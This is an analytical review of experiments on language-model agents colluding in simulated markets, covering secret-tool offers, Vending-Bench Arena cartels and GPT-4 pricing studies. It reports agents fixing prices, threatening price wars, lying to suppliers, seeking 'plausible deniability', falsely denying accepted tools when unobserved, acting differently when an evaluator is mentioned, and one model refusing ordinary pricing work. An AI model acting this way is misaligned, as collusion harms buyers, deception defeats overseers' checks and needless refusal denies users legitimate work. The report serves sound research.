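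These rates are an imperfect measure of cartels. o3 judged its own games as well as those of other models. It also gave very high scores to some deals between a seller and a buyer. In one, a DeepSeek R1 seller asking 14 told a buyer to bid 50 so that they would trade at 32. This might abuse the auction's rules, but a price agreed between a seller and a buyer is not a cartel among sellers. The published examples contain no objection on legal grounds, but they come only from games that scored 9 or 10, so any refusals would not appear among them.

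*Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (Anthropic, 2026) reports a similar result with Anthropic's own models. Three to eight agents set prices in a Bertrand game, all paying the same wholesale price and each maximising its own profit. When they had a private channel, they began to collude almost at once. In the first round, one agent wrote that a price war "just burns everyone's margin" and offered to coordinate who would cover which niches, which is a proposal to divide the market. By round 3, the agents had explicitly agreed on price floors, which would be a crime between real competitors.

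Anthropic also removed the channel and found that the agents matched each other's prices to the penny through a public listings board. It calls this collusion too, but sellers with identical costs would also charge identical prices under perfect competition. Telling the two apart requires knowing how far the prices were above cost, which Anthropic doesn't report. It also doesn't name the models or give the number of runs, so readers can't tell from the experiment whether the stronger models colluded more or less than the weaker ones.

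An agreement may not last. Vending Times (2026) reports that in a simulation of competing vending machines, GPT-5.6 Sol suggested a minimum price and soon sold below it. Tran and Yu would not count an agreement that nobody enforces as a cartel, but the agreement would still be illegal.

### Offers of a secret and unfair advantage

*Voluntary Collusion with Secret Tools in Competing LLM Agents* (Zeng and Rudzicz, 2026) provides a plain count of refusals, which none of these markets does, although its agents played games and did not set prices. In Liar's Bar, four players put cards face down and say what they are, and the next player can challenge the claim. In Cleanup, players compete to pick apples, but the apples stop growing unless someone cleans a shared river.

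Zeng and Rudzicz offered an agent a tool, either a secret channel to one other player or a secret strategic hint for the two of them. In the basic version, they told the agent that the tool was secret and unfair to the other players. The agent could refuse without penalty. If it accepted, it had to name a partner, and the tool became active only if the partner also agreed.

Ten of twelve models accepted both tools at least 98% of the time. Zeng and Rudzicz then made the same offer in neutral terms, still private and exclusive but without saying it was unfair. They later repeated both versions in Liar's Bar with four models from 2026, the last four in the table. The figures are acceptance rates in percent.

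| Model | Channel, "unfair" | Channel, neutral | Hint, "unfair" | Hint, neutral |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seven other open models, 7B to 70B | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 0 | 58 | 0 | 90 |
| GPT-4.1 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 100 | 100 | 98 | 100 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0 | 100 | 0 | 49 |
| GPT-5.5 | 10 | 100 | 28 | 100 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 6 | 100 | 68 | 100 |
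| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0 | 100 | 0 | 56 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 100 | 100 | 0 | 100 |

The two newer OpenAI models declined the openly unfair channel at least 90% of the time, while GPT-4.1 never declined it. This is the clearest sign in these experiments that newer models refuse more. But GPT-5.6 Sol accepted the unfair hint more often than GPT-5.5. Claude Opus 5 accepted the unfair channel every time, while the smaller Claude Sonnet 5 never accepted it. With neutral wording, all four accepted the channel every time.

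Model size made a more consistent difference when the offer mentioned ethical concerns about using the tool. Acceptance then fell to between 0 and 16% among the larger open models and the commercial ones, but three of the four smallest models (7 or 8 billion parameters) still accepted between 55% and 100% of the time. Stronger models seem better at acting on a warning. However, a real invitation to fix prices is unlikely to come with a warning, and would probably sound more like the remark about everyone's margin in Anthropic's game.

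GPT-4.1 often acknowledged in its explanations that an offer was unfair, but justified accepting it by the strategic benefit. When Zeng and Rudzicz removed the instruction to maximise survival and points, GPT-4.1's acceptance of the hint fell from 100% to 14%, though it still always took the channel. The eight open models' behaviour did not change.

A refusal does not always reflect a judgement about fairness. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Qwen2.5 72B were the two models that refused the unfair offers every time, but Claude also declined two tools that were openly available to every player on equal terms. Qwen accepted those tools, so it was the only one of the two that distinguished between fair and unfair help in that test.

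One model's refusal can still protect other players. When GPT-4.1 accepted the hint, it chose Claude Sonnet 4.5 as its partner 97% of the time. Claude declined, so only 3% of GPT-4.1's offers led to an active alliance. In a market, a seller that stays out of a cartel can undercut it, so buyers may benefit even if most of the models would have joined. This depends on that seller still refusing when the invitation is more polite.

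The alliances that did form were harmful. In Liar's Bar games between small open models, partners with a secret channel used 74% of their messages to promise not to challenge each other. Their rate of challenging other players' claims fell from 98% to 31%, and their scores rose from about 10 to 32 points per game.

These acceptance rates still don't show how often models would fix prices. Players are meant to deceive each other in Liar's Bar, and in the basic version the offer came from the game's designer, so a model could reasonably take the channel to be part of the game. When Zeng and Rudzicz removed the mention of the designer, GPT-4.1's acceptance rate fell to 52%, although most models that had accepted the channel before still did. The two price-setting experiments with a private channel give little reason to expect that models would refuse price-fixing more firmly than an unfair trick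 in a card game, even though price-fixing is a well-known crime.

### Whether models admit what they agreed to

Zeng and Rudzicz also asked the four newer models whether they had accepted the tool. In one version, the model read that an observer could check the record of its decision, and in the other, that the observer would see only the model's own report. The table gives the percentage of false denials among models that had accepted the secret channel under neutral wording, with 15 cases for each.

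| Model | Observer can check the record | Observer sees only the report | Only the report, with a penalty for having accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 0 | 47 | 13 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 13 | 40 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0 | 100 | 100 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Claude Opus 5 always accepted the channel, even when told it was unfair, and always admitted this afterwards. Claude Sonnet 5 refused the unfair version every time, but it denied having accepted the neutral version whenever nobody could check. Refusal and disclosure therefore seem to be largely separate traits, and a firm that took one as evidence of the other would be misled.

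Sonnet 5's denials may not have been an attempt to hide wrongdoing, because it also denied accepting fair tools. The two OpenAI models denied accepting the collusive tools but not the fair ones, although Zeng and Rudzicz had only a few fair cases to compare. An auditor would do better to check the message log before asking the model.

Mentioning an evaluator also changed what some models agreed to. Opus 5's acceptance of the unfair channel fell from 100% to 20% when the prompt said that an outside evaluator could inspect the decision, and to 64% when it said that the evaluator could not. In both cases, Sonnet 5 stopped accepting even the neutral offers. Models may therefore refuse more often in a recognizable test than in ordinary use.

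### Missing tests of legal knowledge

There is little evidence that stronger models recognise, refuse or disclose a cartel more often, and almost none on recognition. As of October 2026, it is hard to find any direct test of how well models of different strength know antitrust law. A researcher could easily design one by giving each model the FTC's petrol-station example, with and without a meeting between the owners, and asking which version is legal. The same models could then run the petrol stations, with a channel for messaging each other. Comparing the results would show whether the models that know the law best are also the ones that decline to break it.

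Without this comparison, a low refusal rate has at least two possible explanations. The model may not connect a friendly message about margins with the crime of price-fixing, or it may make the connection and collude anyway. GPT-4.1's plan to avoid the appearance of price-fixing fits the second explanation, but this evidence is a single message from an old model. A reminder of the law might help in the first case but probably not in the second.

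High rates of collusion also limit how much models can differ. *Sticky Collusion* (2026) cites a non-market experiment in which Shi and colleagues observed collusion in 94% of runs across ten models. The models therefore avoided collusion in 6% of runs overall, and if each had the same number of runs, no model could have avoided it in more than 60% of its own.

Developers' own safety reports add little evidence. In *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*, Anderson (2026) searched system cards, the documents in which developers describe how they tested a new model, for tests with several interacting agents. Apart from some basic capability tests for Claude Opus 5, he found only one, the competitive version of the vending-machine simulation.

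Evidence on whether a model would report a rival's offer is even scarcer. In the auction, sellers had no way to contact the regulator, and Anthropic doesn't mention giving its agents one. The closest case doesn't involve pricing. Anderson notes that when OpenAI's agents coordinated an attack on the company Hugging Face during a cybersecurity test in 2026, there was no evidence that any agent had tried to report or stop the others. He cautions that the agents that found the shared message board had probably already been looking for ways to cheat, so they would have been unlikely to report the others.

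## Models that call price-fixing illegal and then do it

GPT-4.1 planned to coordinate without seeming to fix prices, which suggested that a model can know the law and collude anyway. There is a fuller record of newer models' reasoning from Vending-Bench, a business simulation by Andon Labs, which tests AI agents. At least two releases of Claude noted in the simulation that price-fixing was or might be illegal and later began arranging it with a competitor.

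### A year of competing vending machines

Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* describes the solo version, in which an agent runs a simulated vending machine business for a year. The agent orders stock, sets prices, pays daily fees and negotiates with suppliers, some of whom are dishonest. In the competitive version, Vending-Bench Arena, several agents run machines at the same location. Lukas Petersson of Andon Labs explained in a talk, summarised by AI Engineer (2026), that these agents can undercut each other or negotiate deals. They communicate by email under human pseudonyms.

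Customers in the Arena almost always choose the cheapest option. This makes the market closer to the one in which Bichler and colleagues sent every buyer to the cheaper seller than to the two-seller market solved earlier. When every buyer goes to the cheaper seller, the competitive price is near cost.

The instructions quoted in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 required each agent to outperform the others and maximise its profits relative to theirs. After a year, all but the most profitable agents would be shut down. The quoted instructions don't mention collusion or the law. *Andon Labs*, by hugobowne, records the same threat in the tests of an earlier model, Claude Mythos Preview.

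A cartel that raises everyone's profit equally does not help an agent that is trying to maximise its profit relative to its rivals'. In the two-seller market solved earlier, two sellers that each maximised the gap between their own profit and their rival's would charge 1.25, well below the competitive price of 1.473, because taking a customer would both raise a seller's own profit and lower its rival's. The Arena's relative-profit goal should therefore discourage lasting cartels and reward agents that break them. A cartel can still help an agent that plans to cheat, or that joins one rival against another.

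Nobody enforces the law in the simulation. In the July 2026 runs, the agents could write to management, but TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* (2026) reports that every complaint got the same automatic reply, saying it "may or may not be acted upon", and that nobody intervened. Only rivals could punish an agent, by cutting their prices or refusing to deal with it.

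### Four releases of Claude

Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, competed against Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.2. It organised what the business magazine Inc. calls a "price cartel", and while recruiting one rival it wrote that GPT-5.2 was already coordinating with it. According to the fan site Claude World, it recruited all three competitors. The cartel's price for bottled water was $3, and Futurism quotes Opus 4.6 as writing, "My pricing coordination worked!" Andon Labs later saw similar conduct from Claude Opus 4.7 and Mythos Preview.

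Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.8 fixed prices less often than its predecessors and showed none of their lying or attempts to gain power over rivals. But it still joined cartels. After agreeing to one, it raised the prices of its main drinks by about 34%, and a little later it wrote that "the collusion held perfectly". When a rival's price fell below the agreed level, the model threatened a price war that the rival would lose.

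Opus 4.8 also did worse commercially than Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 in the Arena, but most of its mistakes had nothing to do with honesty. It sent roughly thirty times as much money to fraudulent wholesalers as Opus 4.7 did, left its machine mostly empty and refused to lower the price of a Coke that nobody was buying. It is less clear whether honesty weakened its bargaining. Opus 4.7 talked suppliers down to about half the price that Opus 4.8 accepted, sometimes by inventing rival quotes, but GPT-5.5 quoted real prices and still earned more than Opus 4.7.

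Claude Fable 5, which followed in June, is the same underlying model as Mythos 5 with extra safeguards that were never triggered in these tests. Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* (2026) calls it a partial step back. In five Arena runs against Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, Fable 5 proposed every cartel that formed. It described price-fixing as "unethical and illegal, even in a simulation", but later in the same run considered offering a competitor a price agreement that could pass as "market stabilization".

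Claude Opus 5 came out in July and competed against GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi K3. It recognised that price-fixing could violate the Sherman Act. TechRepublic reports that it later proposed that the sellers set price floors or divide the products among themselves. It also started a wholesale business without being told to, and the Japanese site TechFeed says that it offered competitors bulk discounts if they followed its retail prices. Fable 5 had similarly planned to control a competitor's pricing by making him dependent on it for supplies. Supplying rivals gives an agent a way to punish them that ordinary cartel members don't have.

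| Arena comparison | Model | Part in price agreements | Commercial result |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2026, five runs | Claude Fable 5 | Proposed all of them | Last |
| June 2026, five runs | Claude Opus 4.8 | Accepted proposals | Ahead of Fable 5 |
| June 2026, five runs | GPT-5.5 | Never accepted | Ahead of Fable 5 |
| July 2026, six runs | Claude Opus 5 | Proposed or joined; broke 11 truces | About $7,000 |
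| July 2026, six runs | GPT-5.6 Sol | Proposed a price floor; broke 2 truces | About $7,400 |
| July 2026, six runs | Kimi K3 | Joined; broke 1 truce | About $3,200 |

Some press reports give Opus 5's balance in the competition as $11,182, but that is its score in the solo benchmark.

The Claude model that proposed cartels did not earn the most in either comparison. Fable 5, Anthropic's most capable generally available model at the time, proposed every agreement and finished last. Among these models, greater general capability went with more attempts at collusion in one case, but not with more success at it.

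### How firm the counts are

Five runs are too few to measure how often a model colludes. In other business simulations, which Andon Labs ran internally, cartels formed in 9 of 12 runs with Fable 5 and 4 of 12 with Opus 4.8. If the two models were equally prone to form cartels, a gap at least this wide would appear about one time in ten (Fisher's exact test, two-sided p = 0.0995). The difference suggests that Fable 5 is more prone to form cartels, but it could disappear with a few more runs.

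The emails support the same conclusion. Fable 5 sent about six times as many messages to other agents as Opus 4.8, so it had more chances to propose a deal. Andon Labs says that after adjusting for this, Fable 5's rate of coordinating emails was still more than double Opus 4.8's. If that rate is a share of all emails, Fable 5 sent more than twelve times as many coordinating emails in total. Anthropic repeats the finding as a doubled "rate of collusion", which is a stronger claim because several emails can concern the same agreement.

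Comparisons across releases are even weaker because the opponents changed each time. A cartel needs at least two willing members. Opus 4.6 faced three rivals and recruited them all, while Fable 5 faced only GPT-5.5, which rejected every proposal. But GPT-5.5 had joined price cartels in an earlier Arena comparison with Opus 4.7, so its refusals with Fable 5 may partly reflect which model proposed the cartel, or how.

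The gap in broken truces, 11 against 2 and 1, is less decisive than it looks. We can't calculate rates without knowing how many truces each model entered, and a model that enters more truces has more to break. Several breaches may also have come from one dispute in a single run.

### When a broken agreement lowers the price

When GPT-5.6 Sol offered the price floor mentioned earlier, all three agents were buying drinks at $1.50 a bottle. Reece (2026) quotes TechCrunch's account, in which Sol proposed that nobody sell below $2.15, the others agreed, and Sol immediately cut its own price to $2.14.

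Sol gave up one cent of a 65-cent margin. If the three machines would otherwise have split the customers equally, and everyone now went to the cheapest machine, Sol's profit on drinks would nearly triple until the others noticed. Buyers saved a cent but still paid 43% more than the wholesale price. They would save much more if the betrayed sellers cut their prices too, because each round of undercutting would bring the price closer to cost.

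Opus 5's breaches could also be good for buyers. In one case it abandoned an agreement with Kimi K3 and did not tell Kimi for a week. Kimi kept to the agreed price while both competitors undercut it. Kimi lost sales, and the customers who went elsewhere paid less.

A count of broken truces is therefore a poor measure of harm to buyers. It is a better measure of legal risk, since each broken truce on price began as an agreement. Opus 4.8 raised its drinks prices by 34% in a single cartel that held, and that cartel may have cost customers more than several of the cartels that Opus 5 betrayed. How much more depends on the starting price, because if the sellers had just been through a price war, part of the 34% may only have brought prices back to normal.

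Final balances don't show how much collusion harmed customers either, because they also depend on supplier prices, empty machines and refunds. Unpaid refunds were a separate loss to customers in the July runs. TechRepublic reports that Opus 5 paid $8.54 in refunds across all six runs, while GPT-5.6 Sol paid $655 and still won. To find the harm from collusion alone, a researcher would have to compare what customers paid for the same drinks with and without an agreement.

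### From naming the rule to breaking it

Early in the run with the "market stabilization" proposal, Fable 5's reasoning ruled out price-fixing as illegal. Later, when it and a competitor named Owen were losing money to repeated one-cent price cuts, it became unsure whether explicit coordination would break competition rules. It then found a milder name for the agreement that would give it "plausible deniability", and reasoned that at worst Owen would ignore the offer. Andon Labs reports that Fable 5 then pursued the scheme.

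Fable 5's doubt in the middle was unfounded, because its complaint about the price cuts was more or less the plea of ruinous competition, which is no defence in American law. The model had already stated the rule, so a lack of knowledge does not explain the change. It seems to have treated the rule as less certain once following it was expensive.

Opus 4.8 considered whether it might be reported, noted that the simulation had a tool for reporting "unfair behavior", and decided that nothing marked "tacit price coordination" as against the rules. It then emailed its agreement to the other seller. An agreement by email is explicit collusion, not tacit, and the model itself soon called the arrangement collusion. Opus 5 thought of the Sherman Act and then suggested dividing up the products, which was no safer legally.

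In two other passages, Fable 5 described a plan as "technically collusion" and carried on without relabelling it.

Sometimes a model that recognized collusion did refuse to take part. Opus 4.8 turned down an offer from a seller named George because colluding was "risky and probably against the rules". The older Claude Sonnet 4.5 had refused on the ground that ethics mattered more than short-term gains. Andon Labs concludes that Opus 4.8 declined unethical actions out of fear of the consequences, whereas earlier models had reasoned about right and wrong. Buyers benefit from either kind of refusal at the time, but a model that refuses out of fear will probably keep refusing only while it expects a penalty. An agent that runs an Arena business for a year has plenty of time to learn that no penalty comes.

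Refusing to join a cartel can also leave prices unchanged. NeuronFeed's *Claude Fable 5 shows increased deception and price fixing* reports that Fable 5 once declined a cartel in writing while planning to match the other seller's prices. If Fable 5 made that decision independently, a human manager could lawfully have done the same. The email would have satisfied a compliance officer, but customers might still have paid the cartel price.

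The short experiments with message channels did not settle whether models that join a cartel recognize that the proposal is illegal. Fable 5 and Opus 5 both recognized it. How often this happens is unknown, because Andon Labs chose the passages as illustrations and gives no count of the runs in which a model named the law and then obeyed it. A model's written reasoning may also omit what drove its decision.

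Fable 5 lied to suppliers and colluded with competitors, but it would not commit insurance fraud, even when Andon Labs tried to make it. Andon Labs speculates that the model's limits depend on how easily someone could detect an act, not how harmful the act is. That doesn't explain the cartels well, because Fable 5 proposed them by email, and a written offer to fix prices is among the easiest evidence of collusion for an investigator to find. Perhaps the model sees insurance fraud as a crime in any setting and a price agreement as a business tactic. Opus 4.8 called price coordination "a business strategy".

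### Whether the models thought it was only a game

The natural objection is that the models had recognized they were in a simulation. No real customer overpaid and no law applied, so agreeing on prices in a business game may be as innocent as bluffing in poker. A developer might even want a model that can play a corrupt shopkeeper in a story.

The record partly supports the objection. Opus 4.8 justified its cartel partly by noting that "this sim" allowed messages between competitors. Fable 5 reasoned that it could skip a payment to a customer because customers were "part of the simulation anyway". The Arena's instructions also described a contest for survival and stated no rule against deals.

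But Fable 5 did not commit the insurance fraud, so it didn't treat being in a simulation as making everything permissible. It also considered and rejected that excuse for price-fixing, which it called wrong "even in a simulation" before attempting it. Its instructions were to make more money than the others, which is close to what a shop owner might tell a pricing agent, and nobody had asked it to play a corrupt shopkeeper.

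Petersson's answer to the objection, as TechFeed summarises it, is that people can tell a video game from real life, but nobody has established that AI models can distinguish a benchmark from a real business in the same way. A model that colludes only when it believes nothing is real could therefore collude in a real business that it mistakes for a test.

Tests by the UK government's AI Security Institute give some idea of how reliably models can tell real use from simulation. The institute showed models real records of AI use alongside synthetic copies and asked which was which. Anthropic reports that Mythos 5 chose correctly 84% of the time, Opus 4.8 78%, Mythos Preview 72% and Opus 4.7 60%. Guessing would give 50%. The records came from AI safety research rather than pricing, and a pricing agent would have no second record to compare with its own, so its error rate could be quite different.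 An agent that mistook a real market for a simulation could fix real prices.

Awareness of a test can also have the opposite effect, as it seemed to with Opus 5 when Zeng and Rudzicz mentioned an outside evaluator. An agent in the Arena may believe that someone is grading its conduct, or that it is in a harmless game, so the results could understate or overstate how much the same models would collude when working for a real shop.

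In other tests, Anthropic has suppressed a model's internal representation that it is being evaluated. Running the Arena with and without that suppression could separate the two beliefs, because it would show whether Fable 5's cartels depend on its belief that the customers are imaginary.

### What Anthropic's own audits measured

Anthropic's assessments of the same models are more favourable. In its card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5, Anthropic judges that Mythos 5 behaves about as well as Opus 4.8, slightly worse than Mythos Preview, and better than every other earlier Claude model. This judgement rests mainly on an automated audit in which other models investigated each model about 2,900 times. Mythos 5 was also among the best models on nearly every measure in Petri, an open-source audit that allows comparison with other developers' models.

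Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5, dated 24 July, reports "no new concerning alignment properties". Opus 5 scored 2.3 overall for misaligned behaviour, better than Opus 4.8, Sonnet 5 and Fable 5, and Anthropic also reported that it deceived less often than other recent models. Five days later, Andon Labs published the runs with the invented supplier quotes, the ignored refunds and the 11 broken truces.

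Both sets of results can be accurate. Little of what Opus 5 did in the Arena was new, since Opus 4.6 had already formed a cartel, lied to suppliers and withheld refunds. Anthropic disclosed the earlier findings in its June card, which devotes a section to Andon Labs' tests and describes both the regression in Fable 5 and that model's tendency to justify conduct it knew to be wrong.

The audits also test mostly for other kinds of harm. Apart from an overall score for misaligned behaviour, the published Petri measures cover awareness of being evaluated, cooperation with misuse, deception of the user, flattery, and encouragement of a user's delusions. A cartel is meant to make money for the seller using the model, so that seller is neither deceived nor, at first, harmed. The agreement harms buyers, who never spoke to the model. Anthropic's own audit scores some harm to outsiders, including undermining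 third parties and contacting them without permission, but an agent told to make money and given an email account can propose a price floor without clearly doing either.

The tests also differ in length. AI Engineer reports Petersson's estimate that Vending-Bench runs ten to a hundred times longer than some other long-task tests. Fable 5 ruled out price-fixing at the start of its year and reversed that decision only after rivals had repeatedly undercut it. A short audit that tested it with a price-fixing proposal on the first day might well have recorded a refusal.

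One of Anthropic's other findings does match what Andon Labs saw. When Mythos 5 took reckless or destructive steps to complete a user's task, analyses of its internal activity indicated that it was aware at the time that the steps were transgressive. Those cases did not involve prices, but they make it harder to dismiss Fable 5's remarks about the law as empty phrases, because the evidence of awareness does not depend on what Mythos 5 said about itself.

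Later releases have not improved in every respect. In its September 2026 card for Mythos 5.1, Anthropic reports that the model is less honest under pressure than recent Claude models and more often complies with system prompts that ask it to assert things it knows to be false. Sellers also use system prompts to instruct their pricing agents.

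## Markets where agents see only prices

Fable 5 called price-fixing illegal and Opus 5 thought of the Sherman Act when each was considering a message to a competitor. Antitrust law deals largely with such messages, so the models' legal knowledge applied. An agent that sees only its rival's past prices has no message to write. It uses those prices to predict how the rival will react and then picks its own price, all of which a seller may lawfully do alone. An agent that knows the law perfectly and intends to obey it could therefore find nothing in this task to refuse.

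### Two GPT-4 agents and two prompts

*Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer, 2024; results last revised August 2026) reports the experiment that several later pricing studies copied. The first step was to find a model that could set prices competently. Each of five models ran a monopoly three times, for 300 rounds each time, with an instruction to maximize long-run profit. Only GPT-4 found the monopoly price, and it did so in all three runs. From round 101 on, it earned 99% of the best possible profit in 96% of rounds.

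Claude 2.1 failed this test partly because it refused to set prices. Two of its three runs stopped, in rounds 2 and 6, after ten consecutive refusals. One refusal cited the risk that its advice "could potentially manipulate prices or take advantage of consumers". This is the only ethical objection to the task that Fish and colleagues report, and it was misplaced, because the model was pricing for a monopolist, which has no competitor to collude with. Sellers could not use a model that treats pricing itself as unethical, so developers have a good reason to train this kind of caution away.

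Fish and colleagues then put two GPT-4 agents in the two-seller market solved earlier. Each agent saw both sellers' prices and its own sales and profits for the last 100 rounds, along with plans and insights it had written for itself in the previous round. The agents did not know the demand formula or that their rivals were language models, and they could not communicate with each other.

The two prompts differed only in their last few lines. Both made long-run profit the top priority and asked the agent to explore many pricing strategies. The profit prompt added that the agent should not "take actions which undermine profitability". The sales prompt allowed risky or aggressive exploration and included a reminder that "pricing lower than your competitor will typically lead to more product sold". Neither mentioned collusion, retaliation or the law. The main experiment had 21 runs with each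 prompt, and the table gives averages for the last 50 rounds.

| Set-up | Runs | Average price | Average profit per seller | Δ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Competitive benchmark | – | 1.473 | 22.29 | 0 |
| GPT-4, sales prompt | 21 | 1.689 | 28.62 | 0.55 |
| GPT-4, sales prompt, early profit preferred | 12 | 1.685 | 28.25 | 0.52 |
| GPT-5.2, profit prompt | 21 | 1.79 | 27.19 | 0.43 |
| GPT-4, profit prompt | 21 | well above 1.689 | close to 33.75 | close to 1 |
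| Monopoly benchmark | – | 1.925 | 33.75 | 1 |

Buyers paid more than the competitive price with either prompt. The sales prompt led to prices 15% above that level. If both sellers kept their prices there, buyers would have a surplus of about 52 instead of 71.5. Prices were much higher with the profit prompt and exceeded the monopoly price in some runs. The pattern held under random changes in demand and a difference in quality between the two products.

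The GPT-5.2 runs date from February 2026. With the profit prompt, GPT-5.2 seems to have charged less than GPT-4, but its average price was still 22% above the competitive level. The results don't link the improvement to legal knowledge or safety training. The evidence that GPT-5.2 prices high on average is stronger in these 21 runs than in Tran and Yu's eight inconclusive sessions.

In a variation of the sales prompt, Fish and colleagues told GPT-4 that early profit was always preferable to later profit. Prices hardly changed, which fits the earlier calculation that even very impatient sellers can sustain a price at this level.

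Bichler and colleagues, who reused these prompts, point out that the sales prompt contains a directional hint about undercutting, so the two prompts differ in more than tone. But GPT-4 already knew what the hint said. When Fish and colleagues asked fresh agents whether a lower price than the competitor's would typically sell more, agents with either prompt answered yes 20 times out of 20. The hint seems to have changed which knowledge GPT-4 used. Legal knowledge may work the same way, so that a model that can recite the Sherman Act doesn't use it until something in the task brings it up.

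### Worries about a price war

To find out why the agents kept prices high, Fish and colleagues split the agents' written plans into 88,419 sentences. Only 239 of them, about one in 370, mention a price war. Of those, 221 are closer in meaning to avoiding a price war than to starting one. The profit prompt produced 60% of these 221 sentences, compared with slightly under half of all the sentences.

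An agent's written worry about a price war may not affect the price it sets. To test this, Fish and colleagues used a method they call implantation. They rewound all 42 runs to early rounds, replaced an agent's plan with a one-sentence warning against provoking a price war, erased its insights, and had it choose a price again. Over 3,024 trials, the new price was on average 0.039 higher than the original. Implanting advice to undercut lowered the price by 0.038.

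The insights were missing in both cases, so their absence cannot explain the 0.077 price gap between the two kinds of plan, which is about a sixth of the distance from the competitive to the monopoly price. The trials covered single prices in rounds 2 to 13, so they show that plans affect prices, but not that worries about price wars account for the whole markup.

The actual retaliation was weaker than these worries suggest. Fish and colleagues estimated how seller $i$'s price depended on its own and its rival $j$'s price in the round before:

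$$p_{i,t}=k_i+g\,p_{i,t-1}+h\,p_{j,t-1}+\varepsilon_{i,t}$$

Here $k_i$ is a constant for each seller and run, $g$ measures how closely a seller sticks to its own last price, $h$ measures how closely it follows its rival, and $\varepsilon$ is what the other terms leave unexplained. With the profit prompt, $g$ was 0.484 and $h$ was 0.103. With the sales prompt, they were 0.280 and 0.022. If a rival permanently cut its price by 10 cents, a seller with the profit prompt would lower its own price by about one cent in the next round and by two cents eventually, since $0.103/(1-0.484)\approx0.20$.

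Fish and colleagues describe this behaviour as consistent with reward and punishment. By Tran and Yu's standard it would not count as punishment, because even a seller that cares only about current profit would match 29 to 44% of a rival's cut. The average may hide harsher responses to large cuts, which were probably rare once prices had settled. But both agents may have kept their prices high to avoid a price war that neither would have started, in which case buyers would pay just as much as if the threat were real.

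### Dividing a market, and the wording of the goal

Sellers can also avoid competing by leaving whole products to each other. Lin, Ojha and colleagues (2024), in *Strategic Collusion of LLM Agents*, tested for this in Cournot competition, in which firms choose how much to produce and their total output determines the price. Lee notes that the first version used GPT-4o and GPT-3.5, and a May 2025 revision covers six models.

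Two copies of a model each ran a firm that made products A and B for 50 rounds, without knowing how long the game would last. The price of each product was $100-Q/2$, where $Q$ is its total quantity. One firm could make A for 40 a unit and B for 50, and the other firm's costs were the reverse. In a run with GPT-4.1, each firm ended up as the only seller of the product it made more cheaply, and buyers kept 72.6% of the surplus they would have had under competition.

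The competitive price in this market is 63.3. A product's only seller would maximize its profit by charging 70, which would leave buyers with 67% of the surplus they get at the competitive price. If the results were similar for both products, the GPT-4.1 run implies a price of nearly 69, close to full collusion.

It is partly efficient for each firm to specialize in the product it makes more cheaply, but Lin and colleagues got a similar division when the costs were 49 and 50, where the saving is negligible. A more serious weakness is that they told the models in the prompt that producing very little of a product, or even none, might be justified if it raised profit. This comes close to suggesting that a firm leave one of the markets, so the result is weaker evidence of spontaneous collusion than the pricing experiment. In *Strategic AI in Cournot Markets* (2026), five firms run by GPT-4 also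 restricted output, though they did not split the market evenly. The four largest, with 95% of the market between them, produced less than the competitive quantity in all three experiments, while the smallest produced more.

*Is the Next Antitrust Problem the Prompt to an AI Agent?* (Jain and Kiran, 2025) reports a small experiment with business language in prompts, set in a similar market. Two firms run by Google's Gemini chose quantities of two products for ten rounds. When the prompt included the phrase "efficient decision-making", the firms had divided the products completely after two rounds. When the prompt included instructions to outperform the competitor and capture market share, they took five rounds to divide the products partially.

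Jain and Kiran suggest that an instruction to dominate gives a model many tactics to weigh, while an instruction to be efficient leads directly to a split. A simpler explanation is that a firm trying to outperform its rival has a different goal from one seeking profit, and in the two-seller pricing market that goal alone would lower the price to 1.25. Jain and Kiran give no prices, production costs or number of repetitions, so we can't tell whether buyers were worse off. Their practical concern is still reasonable, because a compliance department would probably prefer wording about efficiency to wording about attack. The choice of language may also matter, since Neves and Bussmann (2026), in *Smart Agent-Based Modelling with LLMs*, found that results differed between English and Portuguese.

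### Where a legal check could enter

Fish and colleagues print an example, from a slightly different prompt, of the information an agent works from. The agent's goal is long-run profit. Its record shows that undercutting pays, since it earned 52.90 in round 4 by charging 1.75 when its rival charged 2.50. The rival then lowered its price in every later round on the record, to 2.25, 2.00, 1.90, 1.85 and finally 1.80.

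By round 9, each agent charged 1.80 and earned 32.66. An agent that cut its price to about 1.61 would earn roughly 36.4 in the next round if its rival stayed at 1.80. An agent that expects its rival to cut its price too has a reason not to cut, and if both agents reason this way, the price stays 22% above the competitive level.

A model that considered the law at any point in this sequence would find no violation, since a firm that decides alone may pursue profit, watch its rivals' prices and anticipate their reactions. Better legal knowledge might even strengthen that conclusion, because it includes the rule that restraint without an agreement is usually lawful. Fish and colleagues also raise the possibility that models could learn collusive pricing from published antitrust cases, although they have no evidence that this has happened.

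Fish and colleagues print 400 sentences from GPT-4's plans, and none mentions the law. Half of these sentences were chosen at random within each topic. If at least one in 50 sentences in the plans mentioned the law, the random half would almost certainly have included one. Rarer mentions could easily be missing, since none of the random sentences mentions a price war either.

Two of the 400 sentences advise against deep price cuts because a price war could hurt "industry profits". A seller that counts its rival's profit as a reason not to cut its own price is thinking as a cartel would. The phrase might interest an investigator looking for anticompetitive intent under Section 5 of the FTC Act, but it does not prove an agreement.

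In one of Lin and colleagues' runs, where the two products cost the same to make, Claude 3.7 Sonnet planned to watch whether its competitor was "attempting coordination or market division". Agreeing to divide a market is illegal, but the possibility appears in the published excerpt only as information about the rival's strategy. GPT-4.1's excerpts likewise mention possible retaliation but not the law.

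Newer models could differ, but the available studies did not look for legal remarks. Lee and Park sorted their agents' reasoning into eight categories, including the risk of a price war and a long-term cooperative posture, but none covered legality. They found that the model with the highest profits, Claude Sonnet 4.5, accurately described its own cooperative intent, which is one thing a legal check would require.

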